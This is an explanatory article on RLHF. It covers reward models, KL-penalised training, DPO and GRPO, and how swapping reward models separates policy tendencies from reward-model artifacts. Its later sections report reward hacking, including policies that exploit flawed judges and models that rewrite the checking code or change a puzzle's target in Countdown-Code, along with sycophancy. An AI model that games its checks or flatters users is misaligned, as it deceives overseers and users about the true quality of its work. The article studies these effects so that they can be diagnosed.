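# Policy Tendencies and Reward-Model Artifacts in RLHF: How Swapping the Reward Model Tells Them Apart

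## How RLHF turns preferences into behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a score. Further training then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later on text summarization, and it became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after its initial training on web text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method mainly with the style of modern assistants, including their warmth, tone and way of laying out answers.

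RLHF also has side effects. It can make models wordier or quicker to agree with the user, or raise their reward scores while their answers get worse. Such an effect might come from RLHF itself, or from a flaw in one reward model, in which case a better reward model would not produce it. Telling these apart requires knowing what goes into the training and in what order.

### From web text to preference pairs

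Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This teaches it to continue documents, not to answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

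Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that conversion. The training objective stays the same, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which most later work follows. The team hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, and in RLHF it is the language model itself. The SFT model is the starting policy for RLHF, and researchers measure how far training has moved the model from it.

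RLHF collects comparisons rather than more demonstrations because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) formalises the difficulty by describing text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each step appends that token to the text. Every component has an obvious definition except the reward. A letter of condolence has no winner, as a game of Go does, so somebody has to construct its reward from data.

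Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the one a person preferred. To gather this data quickly, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. They did this for about 33,000 prompts, and most of the answers came from SFT models.

The label records which answer won but not why. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (not Lambert's book of the same title). A user asks who the president of South Africa is. The losing answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The winning answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The winner is more accurate, but it is also longer and more cautious, so from this pair alone a reward model could just as well learn to reward length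 or caveats. Thousands of further pairs narrow the possibilities, but they cannot separate two features that nearly always occur together.

### The reward model

Engineers usually make a reward model out of a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the final layer that produces tokens, and trained it to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. To connect that number to the labels they used, as nearly everyone does, the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

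P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability the formula gives to the choices people made. Those choices are noisy, since even InstructGPT's screened labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

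Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding a constant C(x), which may depend on the prompt but not on the answer, to every score therefore leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as scores of 103 and 102. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models, but a median across models means little if each has its own C(x). They therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Raw scores from different reward models can't be meaningfully compared until they are put on a common zero.

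### Optimizing the policy

In the last stage the policy answers a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 in the case of InstructGPT, and the reward model scores the answers in place of people. Training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer sampled from π, and π₀ is the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become since training began. If every answer π gives is eight times as likely as it was under π₀, the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1 units, called nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses β = 0.04 as its standard setting. At that setting, a policy that has moved 10 nats loses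 0.4 points of reward, so the move is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 0.4.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers. Far outside that range its scores are effectively guesses, and a policy trained on them can end up with high scores and bad answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The paper also proves that the constant C(x) does not change the best policy at this stage, which has a known formula, because C(x) adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. The scale of the scores does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

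No one can solve this optimization directly for a large network, so developers approach it in small steps. In the classic algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected score, and the advantage is the actual result minus the expected one. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the feature that made the method stable, a clip on each update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction relative to the previous version of the policy, moving it further in that direction no longer increases the objective. The clip limits how fast the policy changes from step to step, while the KL penalty limits its total distance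 from the starting policy. In practice, engineers apply the penalty token by token, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model, a network often as large as the policy. Instead, the policy generates many answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original work, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 5, 3, 3 and 1. The average is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the first answer gets an advantage of about +1.4, the last about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction. Liu and colleagues note that, for mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model in GRPO with an automatic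 checker, in which case no learned preference score is involved.

Companies repeat these stages, though textbooks present them as a single pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers update the preference data and the reward models. A commercial assistant may therefore show the effects of several reward models, none of which outsiders have seen.

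### Best-of-N and DPO

Two neighbouring methods matter for tracing causes, because each leaves out a piece of the pipeline.

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This selection shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The starting policy could already have produced any of the selected answers. A larger N gives better answers as long as the reward model scores them accurately, but it also makes it more likely that the selected answer is one the reward model overrates. Best-of-N can therefore expose a reward model's faults without any reinforcement learning.

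Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the KL-penalized objective and showed that its best policy determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, as

β · log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

This is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes the answer than the starting policy did. It differs from r only by a constant that is the same for both answers in a pair. That constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the expression can replace r there. Training is then ordinary classification on the preference pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting policy, with larger steps for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Training needs no sampling from the policy and no separate reward model.

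DPO has no reward model to swap. An experimenter can compute a reward from the finished policy, but that reward only re-expresses the policy, so it can't be replaced while everything else stays fixed. To find out why a DPO-trained model behaves as it does, the experimenter has to change the preference pairs, the starting policy or β instead.

### Three behaviours and one question

Length inflation is a policy's tendency to give longer answers after RLHF than its starting policy gave to the same prompts, without a matching gain in content. Earlier researchers mostly dismissed it as an artifact of PPO, according to Singhal and colleagues, who attribute it mainly to the reward models based on their own experiments.

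Sycophancy is the tendency to accommodate what a user seems to want or believe at the expense of sound judgment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) attributes it partly to the human preference judgments used in RLHF, whereas *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats it as one case of a broader process in which models revise their answers to fit whatever information the prompt contains.

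Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score keeps rising on the driving reward model, the one it trains against, while the independently judged quality of its answers stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a research team trains one starting policy against one reward model, finds that behaviour X has increased, and publishes the result under the heading "RLHF causes X". What has the team shown?

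A single before-and-after comparison shows that a behaviour appeared when one starting policy, one set of preference pairs, one reward model and one optimizer were combined. Any one of these may have caused it, so the result doesn't show that RLHF in general does. For example, earlier researchers attributed longer answers to PPO, Singhal and colleagues attributed them to the reward models, and Lambert points to people, since users and labelers on average like longer, more complete answers. All three explanations predict longer answers after RLHF, so the comparison can't tell them apart.

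The reward model and the SFT model that the policy starts from can also influence each other. In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model began as an SFT model, and Ouyang and colleagues then used reward-model scores to decide which SFT model to keep, so a quirk in either could have passed to the other. Lambert warns that the random seed can noticeably change the final model and advises teams to run several seeds and settings in search of the strongest result, so a published run may be a lucky one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that predict held-out preferences equally well can still score the answers produced by optimization differently. Learning whether a behaviour would have appeared with another equally accurate reward model therefore requires training the same policy again with that model.

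## Four places a behaviour can come from

A behaviour that appears after RLHF can come from the starting policy, from the training procedure, from a bias that many reward models share, or from a quirk of one reward model. Developers need to know which, because the fixes differ. The behaviour will probably persist if they replace the reward model when the cause is a bug in the training code, or debug the code when the cause is labelers' preference for long answers.

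### Defining the sources

A behaviour can already be present in the starting policy, which gives a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. If 60% of its answers to a prompt are long, that tendency comes from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

The training procedure is everything the engineers choose for the RLHF stage except the reward model: the algorithm and its code, the KL coefficient β, the prompts and their order, and the random seed, which determines the answers the policy samples. The starting policy and the training procedure make up the policy side. A policy-side tendency appears whichever reward model is used.

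A shared reward bias appears in many reward models, usually because they share training data or a pretrained base model. The four reward models that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines for stylistic biases were all trained on the Skywork dataset. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces a different bias to the pretrained language models that reward models are built on. Reward models built on Gemma and on Llama ranked words about agency and communion (roughly, getting ahead and getting along) differently, and in one family of reward models a striking gap remained after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Whether a bias counts as shared therefore depends on which reward models are compared. Swapping one Llama-based reward model for another will probably leave a bias inherited from Llama unchanged, whereas swapping in a Gemma-based one may reveal it.

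A reward-model artifact comes from a quirk of one reward model and disappears when an equally good model replaces it. Quirks differ even between models trained on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preferences, and the variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. Part of that spread may only reflect the arbitrary constant in each model's scores, but the rest matters for training. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one of their 25 similarly accurate reward models, the policy became closely tuned to that model's preferences, and the reward models tended to disagree more as training continued.

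### The best policy under a KL penalty

How these sources combine follows from the KL-penalized training objective, which has an exact solution:

π*(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting policy's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores β points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

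The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the DPO expression for the reward, this time with its constant: r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective, for any policy π whatever, turns it into

average of r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum exactly when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the formula similarly and shows that it requires the average of exp(r/β) under the starting policy to be finite, which is always true if rewards have an upper limit. The result is much older than RLHF. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers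 largely rediscovered it.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the fact that the objective, an average over prompts, splits into a separate problem for each prompt. So at the ideal optimum, the mix of training prompts doesn't affect how the policy answers any particular prompt.

### Long answers and short answers

The formula becomes easier to use when answers fall into two classes. Suppose that, for some prompt, every long answer earns δ more reward than every short answer, and that answers within each class score the same. Let p₀ be the starting policy's share of long answers. The formula multiplies the probability of every long answer by exp(δ/β) relative to every short one, so the odds of a long answer, meaning its probability divided by that of a short one, become

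p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(δ/β)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

final log-odds of "long" = starting log-odds of "long" + δ/β

The following numbers are an illustration, not data.

| Long answers at the start | δ/β | Long answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | 54% |
| 30% | +2 | 76% |
| 30% | −1 | 14% |
| 60% | 0 | 60% |

In the last row, the reward model's score doesn't depend on length, but the trained policy still gives long answers most of the time. Someone who looked only at the finished model might think RLHF caused this tendency, when it was already there and RLHF didn't change it.

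In real reward models, the bonus for length varies between answers, so exp(δ/β) becomes the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's long answers, divided by the same average over its short ones. The exponential gives extra weight to high scores, so the spread of scores matters as well as the average. Suppose β is 1 and long and short answers have the same average score, but the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 for long answers and 1 for short ones. The share of long answers still rises from 30% to about 44%.

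The sum also holds for each prompt separately, not for an average over prompts. Suppose two starting policies each give long answers half the time overall. The first gives them 50% of the time on every prompt, while the second gives them 10% of the time on half the prompts and 90% on the rest. With δ/β at +2 on every prompt, the first policy ends at 88% long answers overall and the second at about 72%. An experimenter who used only overall averages would wrongly infer that the two policies were trained with different rewards.

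*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to two answers and shows that the starting policy's bias survives even a perfect reward model. Suppose people prefer answer B to answer A by 70 to 30, the reward model reproduces this exactly, and the starting policy gives A nine times as often as B. With β at 1, the best policy still gives A about 79% of the time. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

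Such lopsided starting points are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting policy usually put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is a cause, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks roughly exponentially with length.

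### Splitting the reward's contribution

The bonus δ belongs to a particular reward model, so it can be split. Take a set of reward models that predict preferences about equally well and put their scores on a common scale. Let δ_shared be the average bonus for long answers across the set, and let δ_j be the amount by which reward model j departs from that average. Real training also stops short of the optimum, which calls for a residual, ε:

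final log-odds = starting log-odds + (δ_shared + δ_j)/β + ε

The starting log-odds come from the starting policy, and β and ε come from the training procedure. The term δ_shared represents the shared bias, and δ_j represents the quirk of one reward model.

As an example with invented numbers, let three reward models have bonuses of +1.5, +1 and +0.5 after division by β. The shared part is +1 and the quirks are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. With perfect training, a starting policy that gives long answers 30% of the time would end at 66%, 54% and 41% against the three models. All three runs make long answers more common, but the size of the increase depends on the reward model. In practice ε also varies from seed to seed, so an experimenter needs repeated runs to tell a quirk from noise.

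*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward term in a related way. It treats an answer's reward as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², as if the reward model were drawn at random, and derives a cautious score to train on. For normally distributed rewards, this score is μ − σ²/(2β). It penalizes answers on which the reward models disagree, which guards against the quirks of individual models, but it doesn't correct a bias they all share, because that bias is part of the mean.

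Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, divide the reward by concept instead. If the properties a reward model responds to are statistically independent, its score is a sum of terms, one each for helpfulness, formality, flattery and so on, and each term adds separately to the log-probability of an answer. Length is rarely independent of the other properties, as the pair of answers about South Africa's president showed, so a δ measured by comparing long answers with short ones also includes the reward for other properties that long answers tend to have.

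The residual covers everything that keeps real training from reaching the ideal. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which approximates policies for new rewards by combining existing ones, attributes this gap to limited network capacity and imperfect optimization. Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty, particularly where an automatic checker supplies the reward, and the formula does not apply to them. Without the penalty, the ideal policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, and the starting policy matters because it determines which answers training can sample and reinforce.

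### Where a tendency of RL would have to come from

At the ideal optimum, reinforcement learning itself cannot be the source of wordiness or flattery, because the policy contributes only its starting distribution. Changing β does not alter this, since β only scales a preference that the reward model already has. No value of β will lengthen the answers if δ is zero, but a weak penalty can lengthen them greatly if δ is positive. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that ordinary PPO produced answers close to the model's maximum length, while PPO with a strict KL penalty kept them shorter. Any tendency that RL itself adds must come from imperfect optimization (ε).

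There is good evidence that ε can be large. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that GRPO makes wrong answers longer because it divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, every token of the short answer receives a push of −0.01 and every token of the long one −0.001. Training therefore discourages short mistakes more strongly than long ones, and wrong answers grow longer even though no part of the reward depends on length. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones. All the popular open-source PPO implementations that the team examined also divide by length, although the PPO objective does not call for it.

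In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed only the loss function between two training runs of a model that handles images and text. Its answers grew longer under GRPO but shorter under group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which measures and clips probability changes over whole answers instead of single tokens. The reward was the same in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference.

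The choice of prompts can also matter, although it does not at the ideal optimum. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a second language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a stray symbol. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy learned to exploit such a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The reverse never happened. The cause is again GRPO's normalization. Few answers in a group earn any reward on a hard problem, so an accepted bad answer receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy one.

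Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, held the starting policy fixed and varied the order of prompts, the number of answers per prompt, or the learning rate in a coding task with known loopholes. Each change shifted the point at which cheating took over, but that point also shifted when an identical recipe was repeated. The median point from five runs of a recipe differed from the median of five further runs by about 24% on average.

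### Cases that test the definitions

A reward model can have a quirk that the policy trained on it never exploits. One judge that Lyu and colleagues audited accepted a stray symbol as the right answer on 63% of problems, yet a policy without special preparation gave only 5 worthless answers of the kinds they tracked in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bonus to a judge's score in eight settings, for features such as particular words, self-praise or phrases of blessing. In two of the eight, the policy never took advantage of the bonus, which they attribute to the rewarded behaviour being rare. The formula predicts little change when a behaviour starts out rare. With δ/β at +2, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% reaches only about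 0.7%, and real training falls short even of that if the policy hardly ever samples the behaviour. In these cases δ_j is not zero, but there is no behaviour to explain. Good behaviour after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is sound.

It is harder to tell where a behaviour comes from when one starting policy exploits a quirk and another does not. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checked the solution, so a model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. Only two of the eight learned to tamper. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating, and trained them again on the same reward. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of cases at their peak, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. The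 method of cheating also depended on the starting point. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, rewrote the checking code, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without them, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

This behaviour has no single source, because it needs both a flaw in the reward and a policy that sometimes produces answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues measured this by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy always exploited the kind with the highest product first. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. The two contributions add on the log-odds scale, but their effect on a behaviour's share of answers depends on how common the behaviour already is. A push of +2 raises a 30% habit by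 46 percentage points and a 0.1% habit by less than one. The label "artifact" therefore describes a reward model and a starting policy together. If the behaviour disappears when an equally good reward model replaces the first, the label fits for that starting policy and perhaps for no other.

Some biases belong to the raters. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may prefer longer answers without being aware of it. A reward model that learns this preference represents its raters accurately, and any other model that fits the same labels well will learn it too. In the scheme this is a shared reward bias that originates with the labelers. A reward model may also exaggerate what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests for this by comparing how strongly human choices and the model's choices follow a feature on the same pairs of answers. Suppose people choose the longer of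 two comparable answers 60% of the time and the reward model does so 75% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms the human preference is worth 0.41 points and the model's is worth 1.10, so the model added 0.69 points. Whether a developer should also remove the human 0.41 depends on whether labelers' habits are the right target, which experiments on reward models cannot settle.

Extra length is sometimes useful. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained with GSPO on science and chart questions alone, answers became shorter. When they added harder mathematics problems, answers became longer, which they attribute to the more complex reasoning those problems require. In such a case δ is positive because longer answers are better, and the trained policy is doing what its developers wanted. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives an example of unnecessary length. Ordinary GRPO doubled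 the average answer of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version with a rescaled reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average length rose only to 1,178 tokens, so a large gain did not require most of the extra length. The log-odds formula cannot distinguish the two cases, because it measures how much the reward favours length, not whether longer answers are better. Distinguishing them requires a separate measure of quality, preferably one that does not itself reward length.

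## How to run a reward swap and what each result shows

In a reward swap, the experimenter trains the same starting policy a second time against a different reward model and keeps everything else fixed, including the prompts, the algorithm and its settings. If answers grow longer in one run and stay the same length in the other, the reward models explain the difference, provided both runs were fair trials. A swap can reveal only the causes it changes, so how much the experimenter learns depends on what the two reward models have in common.

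### What to change

Two reward models may differ only in their random seed or share almost nothing. The changes below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Change | What the two rewards still share | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained network, preference data | Quirk from chance in fine-tuning |
| Pretraining seed | Pretraining text, preference data | Quirk of one pretrained network |
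| Split of the preference data | Labelers, pretrained network | Quirk from particular pairs |
| Data source | Pretrained network | Shared bias from labelers |
| Base model | Preference data | Shared bias from pretraining |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | Possibly data or base model | Quirks and shared biases together |
| Random or single-feature reward | No learned preferences | Training procedure |

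Changing the reward does not test the starting policy. The experimenter can examine that policy directly by sampling its answers before RLHF and counting how many are long.

The fine-tuning seed sets the order in which a reward model sees the preference pairs and the initial values of its scoring layer. Changing it takes one more fine-tuning run. The pretraining seed sets the network's initial random weights, so changing it means pretraining again. Few teams have the resources for that, although Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differ more when their pretraining seeds differ than when only their fine-tuning seeds do. Splitting the preference data in half and training a reward model on each half tests whether a quirk comes from a few unusual or mislabeled pairs. Because each model learns from half the data, it is fairer to compare the two with each other than with a model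 trained on the full set.

Changing the reward model's data source or base model reveals biases that changing the seed cannot, such as those inherited from the Skywork dataset or from Llama. The InstructGPT recipe builds the reward model from an SFT model, which links it to the policy, and a new base model can also remove that link. An off-the-shelf reward model is the easiest strong swap, but it changes several things at once. If the behaviour disappears, the experimenter can't tell whether the data, the base model or the training recipe made the difference.

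Control rewards replace the reward model with something simpler, such as random scores. Random scores favour no kind of answer on average, so any systematic change they produce must come from the training procedure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used this control in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained a model to reason in Greek. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers cut the share of replies that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%. The share stayed flat in the random-reward run, so the drop came from the reward. The model learned to reason in Greek during supervised fine-tuning, and it still used the right language about 98% of the time after training that rewarded only correctness.

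Using a reward for a single feature, such as one point per hundred tokens for length, shows whether this training setup can lengthen this policy's answers at all. If it can't, a reward model may still score longer answers higher even though training with it doesn't lengthen the policy's answers.

### When the behaviour disappears

Suppose answers grow longer under reward model A but not under reward model B. The usual conclusion is that the extra length was an artifact of A. It follows only if four things are true:

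1. The increase under A is larger than the difference between two runs that differ only in their seed.
2. A and B predict people's preferences about equally well.
3. Both runs trained the policy equally hard.
4. B has no quirk of its own against long answers.

Weaker training is easy to overlook. If B's scores are A's divided by ten, the two reward models rank answers identically and differ only in their units. But at the same β, if the bonus δ/β for long answers is +2 under A, it is only +0.2 under B. A starting policy that gives long answers 30% of the time would then end at 76% under A and 34% under B. With 500 sampled answers per run, 34% is hard to tell from 30%, so the experimenter would wrongly call the length an artifact of A.

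A quirk in B can produce the same result, because a swap between two reward models measures only the difference between their bonuses, δ_A − δ_B. Suppose that, after division by β, the shared bonus is +1, A's quirk is 0 and B's quirk is −1. Length then grows only under A, even though B is the unusual model. The experimenter needs a third and a fourth reward model to find out which of the two is unusual.

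An experimenter should match A and B for accuracy on the policy's own answers, because those are the only answers a reward model scores during RLHF. Benchmarks measure accuracy on answers that other models wrote, and the two accuracies can differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five reward models that differed in how many of their preference pairs came from the policy's own answers. The one trained on no such pairs did best on the benchmark pairs, ranking 76.2% of them correctly, and worst on the policy's own answers, with 58.7%. The one trained only on such pairs did worst on the benchmark (63.0%) and best on the policy's answers (66.0%). In these experiments, reward models with high benchmark accuracy but low accuracy on the policy's answers were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, meaning that the score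 rose while quality fell.

A swap can even lead an experimenter to blame the wrong reward model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training can get stuck on mediocre answers. In the simple class of policies they analyse, the push on an answer is its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. As an invented example, suppose the policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 half of the time, the best answer, worth 1, only 1% of the time, and worthless answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.26. The mediocre answer receives a push of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and the best one a push of 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074, about a sixteenth as much. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first, and it can stay near it for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer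 as worthless prevents this. An experimenter who replaced the accurate reward model with this faulty one would see the mediocre behaviour disappear and might conclude that the accurate one had caused it.

### When the behaviour persists

If answers grow longer under reward models A, B, C and D alike, the experimenter can attribute the length to the policy side only by assuming that the four models share no bias towards long answers and that they actually disagree about this policy's answers.

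A bias shared by all the reward models is the more obvious problem. If the labelers behind all four datasets liked long answers, all four reward models will reward length and all four policies will become wordier, even if the policy contributes nothing. The same happens if long answers are better on these prompts. In the log-odds formula, an increase of similar size under every reward model rules out the individual quirks δ_j as its main cause, but it does not separate the shared bias δ_shared from the training residual ε.

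Other measurements can separate them. To estimate δ without training anything, the experimenter can write pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths and score them with every reward model. The experimenter can also use best-of-N sampling. If the selected answers are longer than the starting policy's average, the reward favours length. If they are not longer but RLHF against the same reward model still lengthens answers, the training procedure is the most likely cause, and a random-reward run can confirm it.

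The other assumption fails when two reward models disagree only about answers the starting policy almost never gives. Shang and colleagues prove that the two trained policies then stay close to each other, even if training uses every possible answer instead of a sample. The guarantee holds for a fixed length of training and weakens quickly as training gets longer. Two reward models can therefore have quite different benchmark scores and still be nearly the same reward for a given policy. You can check in advance whether the swap will change anything by scoring a few hundred of the starting policy's answers with both models and counting how often their rankings differ.

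### Scale, KL and reward variance

Three differences between reward models can make one run weaker than another without any difference in what the reward models favour.

The simplest is scale. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before training, and anyone who runs a swap should do the same. GRPO's normalization does this automatically for each prompt, but it also removes the size of the differences between scores. Four answers that score 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 receive the same advantages as four that score 5, 3, 3 and 1, so a reward model that barely distinguishes the answers influences training as strongly as one that separates them widely.

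Runs can also end at different distances from the starting policy. In the example above, long answers rose from 30% to 76% under A, a KL divergence of about 0.45 nats, and to 34% under B, a divergence of about 0.004. (These figures count only the shift between long and short answers.) Reporting both divergences would have shown that the run under B was weaker. The experimenter can then compare length at equal KL, either by choosing matching checkpoints from the two runs or by adjusting β for each reward model. Adjusting β keeps the swap fair because it is equivalent to rescaling the reward model's scores.

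Equal KL is still an imperfect match, because the KL may come from formatting changes under one reward model and length changes under another. Razin and colleagues also found that accurate reward models typically need less KL to reach a given level of quality. The policy trained with the more accurate reward model will therefore tend to be better at equal KL and to have moved less at equal quality, so a careful study plots the behaviour against both KL and quality.

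The third difference, reward variance, remains after rescaling. It measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to give to one prompt. If those answers all score nearly the same, training has almost nothing to learn from, even when the reward model ranks them correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one.

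They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment to define the true quality of an answer. Besides the five reward models described above, the team built one that ranked every pair correctly but squeezed the scores together. Its variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. They trained the policy three times against each. After the first pass through the prompts, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true quality, though these figures rest on only a handful of reward models. Training on the perfectly accurate model improved true quality significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model also worked better than training directly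 on ArmoRM. Over longer training this advantage reverses, because quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

In a reward swap, a behaviour can therefore fail to appear under B because the policy learns slowly from B. The reward variance on the starting policy's answers takes minutes to compute, and an experimenter should report it next to the accuracy.

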